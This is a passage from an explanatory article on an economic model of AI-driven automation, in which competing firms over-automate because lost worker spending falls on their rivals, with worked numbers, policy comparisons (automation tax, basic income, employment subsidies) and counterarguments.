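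share of income spent on its products × (1 − share of lost pay recovered) × wage = 0.5 × 0.7 × $30 = $10.50.

All the firms sell at the same market price, which falls when customers have less to spend, so the firms share the loss equally. With ten firms, the one that automates keeps the whole $21 saving and loses only $1.05 in sales. Its nine rivals lose the other $9.45.

Automation also becomes harder as a firm moves on to less suitable work. The model assumes that integrating the next job costs k times the share of jobs the firm has already automated, so the firm stops when

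saving − (lost sales ÷ N) = k × share automated.

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales and stop when

saving − lost sales = k × share automated.

The dollar amounts here are invented, but they keep the proportions that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use as an illustration. In the table, k is $42. Profits and wages are hourly averages over all the jobs that existed before AI.

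| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Profit gained per job | Wages lost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $1.31 | $5.25 |
| 2 | 37.5% | $0.98 | $7.88 |
| 10 | 47.5% | $0.25 | $9.98 |
| Very many | 50% | $0 | $10.50 |

If an industry has only one firm, that firm bears all the lost sales, so it automates 25 per cent, the share that maximises the industry's profit. In an industry with very many firms, they automate twice as much, and competition eliminates their entire gain from AI.

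Knowing this doesn't help the firms, because each of the ten does best to automate 47.5 per cent of its jobs whatever the others do. A firm that held back would lose the savings and still face lower prices. If AI cost $24 instead of $9 and integrating it cost nothing, each firm would gain $4.95 an hour by automating a job. But if all ten automated every job, each would save $6 an hour per job and lose $10.50 in sales, leaving it $4.50 worse off than if none had automated.

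Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that the factor of two holds only if integrating AI is costly enough to stop firms well short of full automation. If AI were cheap and easy to integrate, firms would automate everything whether they decided together or separately. Better AI can also make the problem worse. If it produces more per task, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by adopting it, but no firm gains customers when they all do.

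### Where the spending goes

The model initially assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The result changes little as long as they spend only part of their profits there. If they spent half, each of the ten firms would behave as if the industry had only 5.5 firms, and would automate 45.5 per cent of its jobs instead of 47.5.

Wages would also have to fall a long way to stop the automation race. If pay fell from $30 to $10 an hour, a machine costing $9 an hour would save only $1 an hour, and industries with three or fewer firms would stop automating. An industry of ten firms would continue until wages were barely above the cost of the machine.

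A more serious objection is that the money the industry loses may go elsewhere. Economic Forces, responding to a popular story about an AI-driven collapse, points out that every dollar of output is income to someone. Owners spend some of their extra income and save the rest, and savings pay for investment such as data centres. Lower prices also lead people to buy more. On this view, the sales an industry loses because its former workers buy less are matched by gains in other industries.

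The accounting point can't settle the matter, since total spending equals total income in a recession too. The outcome depends on whether owners' savings turn into investment quickly enough to keep people employed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that this would happen in an economy without frictions, because interest rates would fall until other people borrowed and spent the savings. There would then be no case for a corrective tax. They think the loss is real when interest rates are already near zero and can't fall enough, or when displaced workers can't borrow to keep spending while they retrain. They also argue that rich owners buy luxuries or financial assets, and that a maker of cheap furniture can't quickly switch to yachts. Their model contains no interest rate, so these are arguments about what a fuller model would show.

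The model also leaves out a gain when it concludes that workers and owners both lose. Its firms make the same amount of goods however much they automate, so when spending falls, only prices fall. People who keep their income then get the same goods for less money.

Fornaro and Wolf include interest rates and investment in their model, and find that the outcome depends on monetary policy. If the central bank does nothing, automation moves income from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to owners, who save more. Demand falls, firms invest less, and unemployment rises even though productivity has risen. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more because output grows by more than their share shrinks.

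The central bank faces two difficulties. Automation lowers the demand for labour, so full employment may require lower real wages. Employers seldom cut dollar wages, so if real wages have to fall by 3 per cent, prices have to rise by about 3 per cent relative to pay. Later, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero, which the bank can't set. Fornaro and Wolf argue that governments can probably avoid a slump by combining interest rates with tax policy.

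A layoff trap should produce falling profits alongside mass layoffs in industries with many competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale needed to see this. Payroll records so far show weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to automation, but no widespread job losses.

### Taxing automation or paying everyone

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task equal to the sales other firms lose because of it. With ten firms, the tax is $9.45 an hour. It cuts the firm's saving from $21 to $11.55, and the firm stops automating at 25 per cent of tasks, the level that is best for the industry.

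A *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, doesn't change the firm's choice. It adds to the industry's sales, but each firm receives its share of those sales however many people it lays off. Automating one more job still saves the firm $21 and costs it $1.05. A tax on profits doesn't change the choice either. If the government takes a quarter of profits, the choice that gives a firm the highest profit before tax also gives it the highest after tax.

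The table applies their formulas to the industry with ten firms.

| Policy | Share of jobs automated | Share that maximises joint profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 25% |
| Basic income, or a tax on profits | 47.5% | 25% |
| Firms give workers half their profits | 46.8% | 25% |
| Five firms agree to automate less | 37.5% in those five, 47.5% in the others | 25% |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of lost pay | 48.6% | 35.7% |
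| Tax of $9.45 per automated hour | 25% | 25% |

Helping displaced workers recover more of their pay, through retraining or wage insurance, narrows the gap mainly by making automation less harmful. The automation tax could pay for this, and the right tax rate would fall as more workers recovered their incomes.

Scott, who campaigns for basic income, calls the paper's core idea good in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* but argues that it goes wrong about basic income. But the paper's claim concerns only whether firms automate too much, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their result isn't a verdict on every kind of basic income. A payment that keeps a displaced family fed is still useful even if it leaves firms' decisions unchanged. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that, as a side effect, higher sales may attract more firms into the industry, and more firms means more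 automation.

The case against the tax is strongest if lost spending moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $25 in another job, and a machine costs $21 an hour including integration. Automating the job frees time worth $25 at a cost of $21, so the economy gains $4 an hour. With the tax, the machine costs $30.45, so the firm keeps the worker. Before imposing the tax, a government would therefore need to know that the economy was in a slump that interest rates couldn't cure, and it would have to remove the tax when the slump ended.

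The government would also have to measure how much work each firm has automated, which is hard when AI does parts of many people's jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records. They admit that a country acting alone might drive automation abroad, and propose international agreements or border charges like those some governments use for carbon emissions. AI companies' markups, which Lehr and Restrepo see as protection for workers, already raise the price of automation as a tax would, though the companies keep the money.

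Fornaro and Wolf prefer to subsidise employment or cut taxes on labour. In the layoff-trap model, paying a firm $9.45 for each hour of work it leaves to a person would have the same effect on its decision as the tax. A subsidy also lowers the cost of employing people, which helps contain inflation. But the government has to fund the subsidy, whereas the tax raises revenue.

If AI becomes so cheap that automating everything maximises joint profits, there is no excess automation for a tax to correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits. Firms could not respond to that tax by automating more, because they would already have automated everything. Restrepo also considers a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income from it. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI might by then have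 overwhelming political power, and so the most say over whether to adopt either policy, which they would have to pay for.
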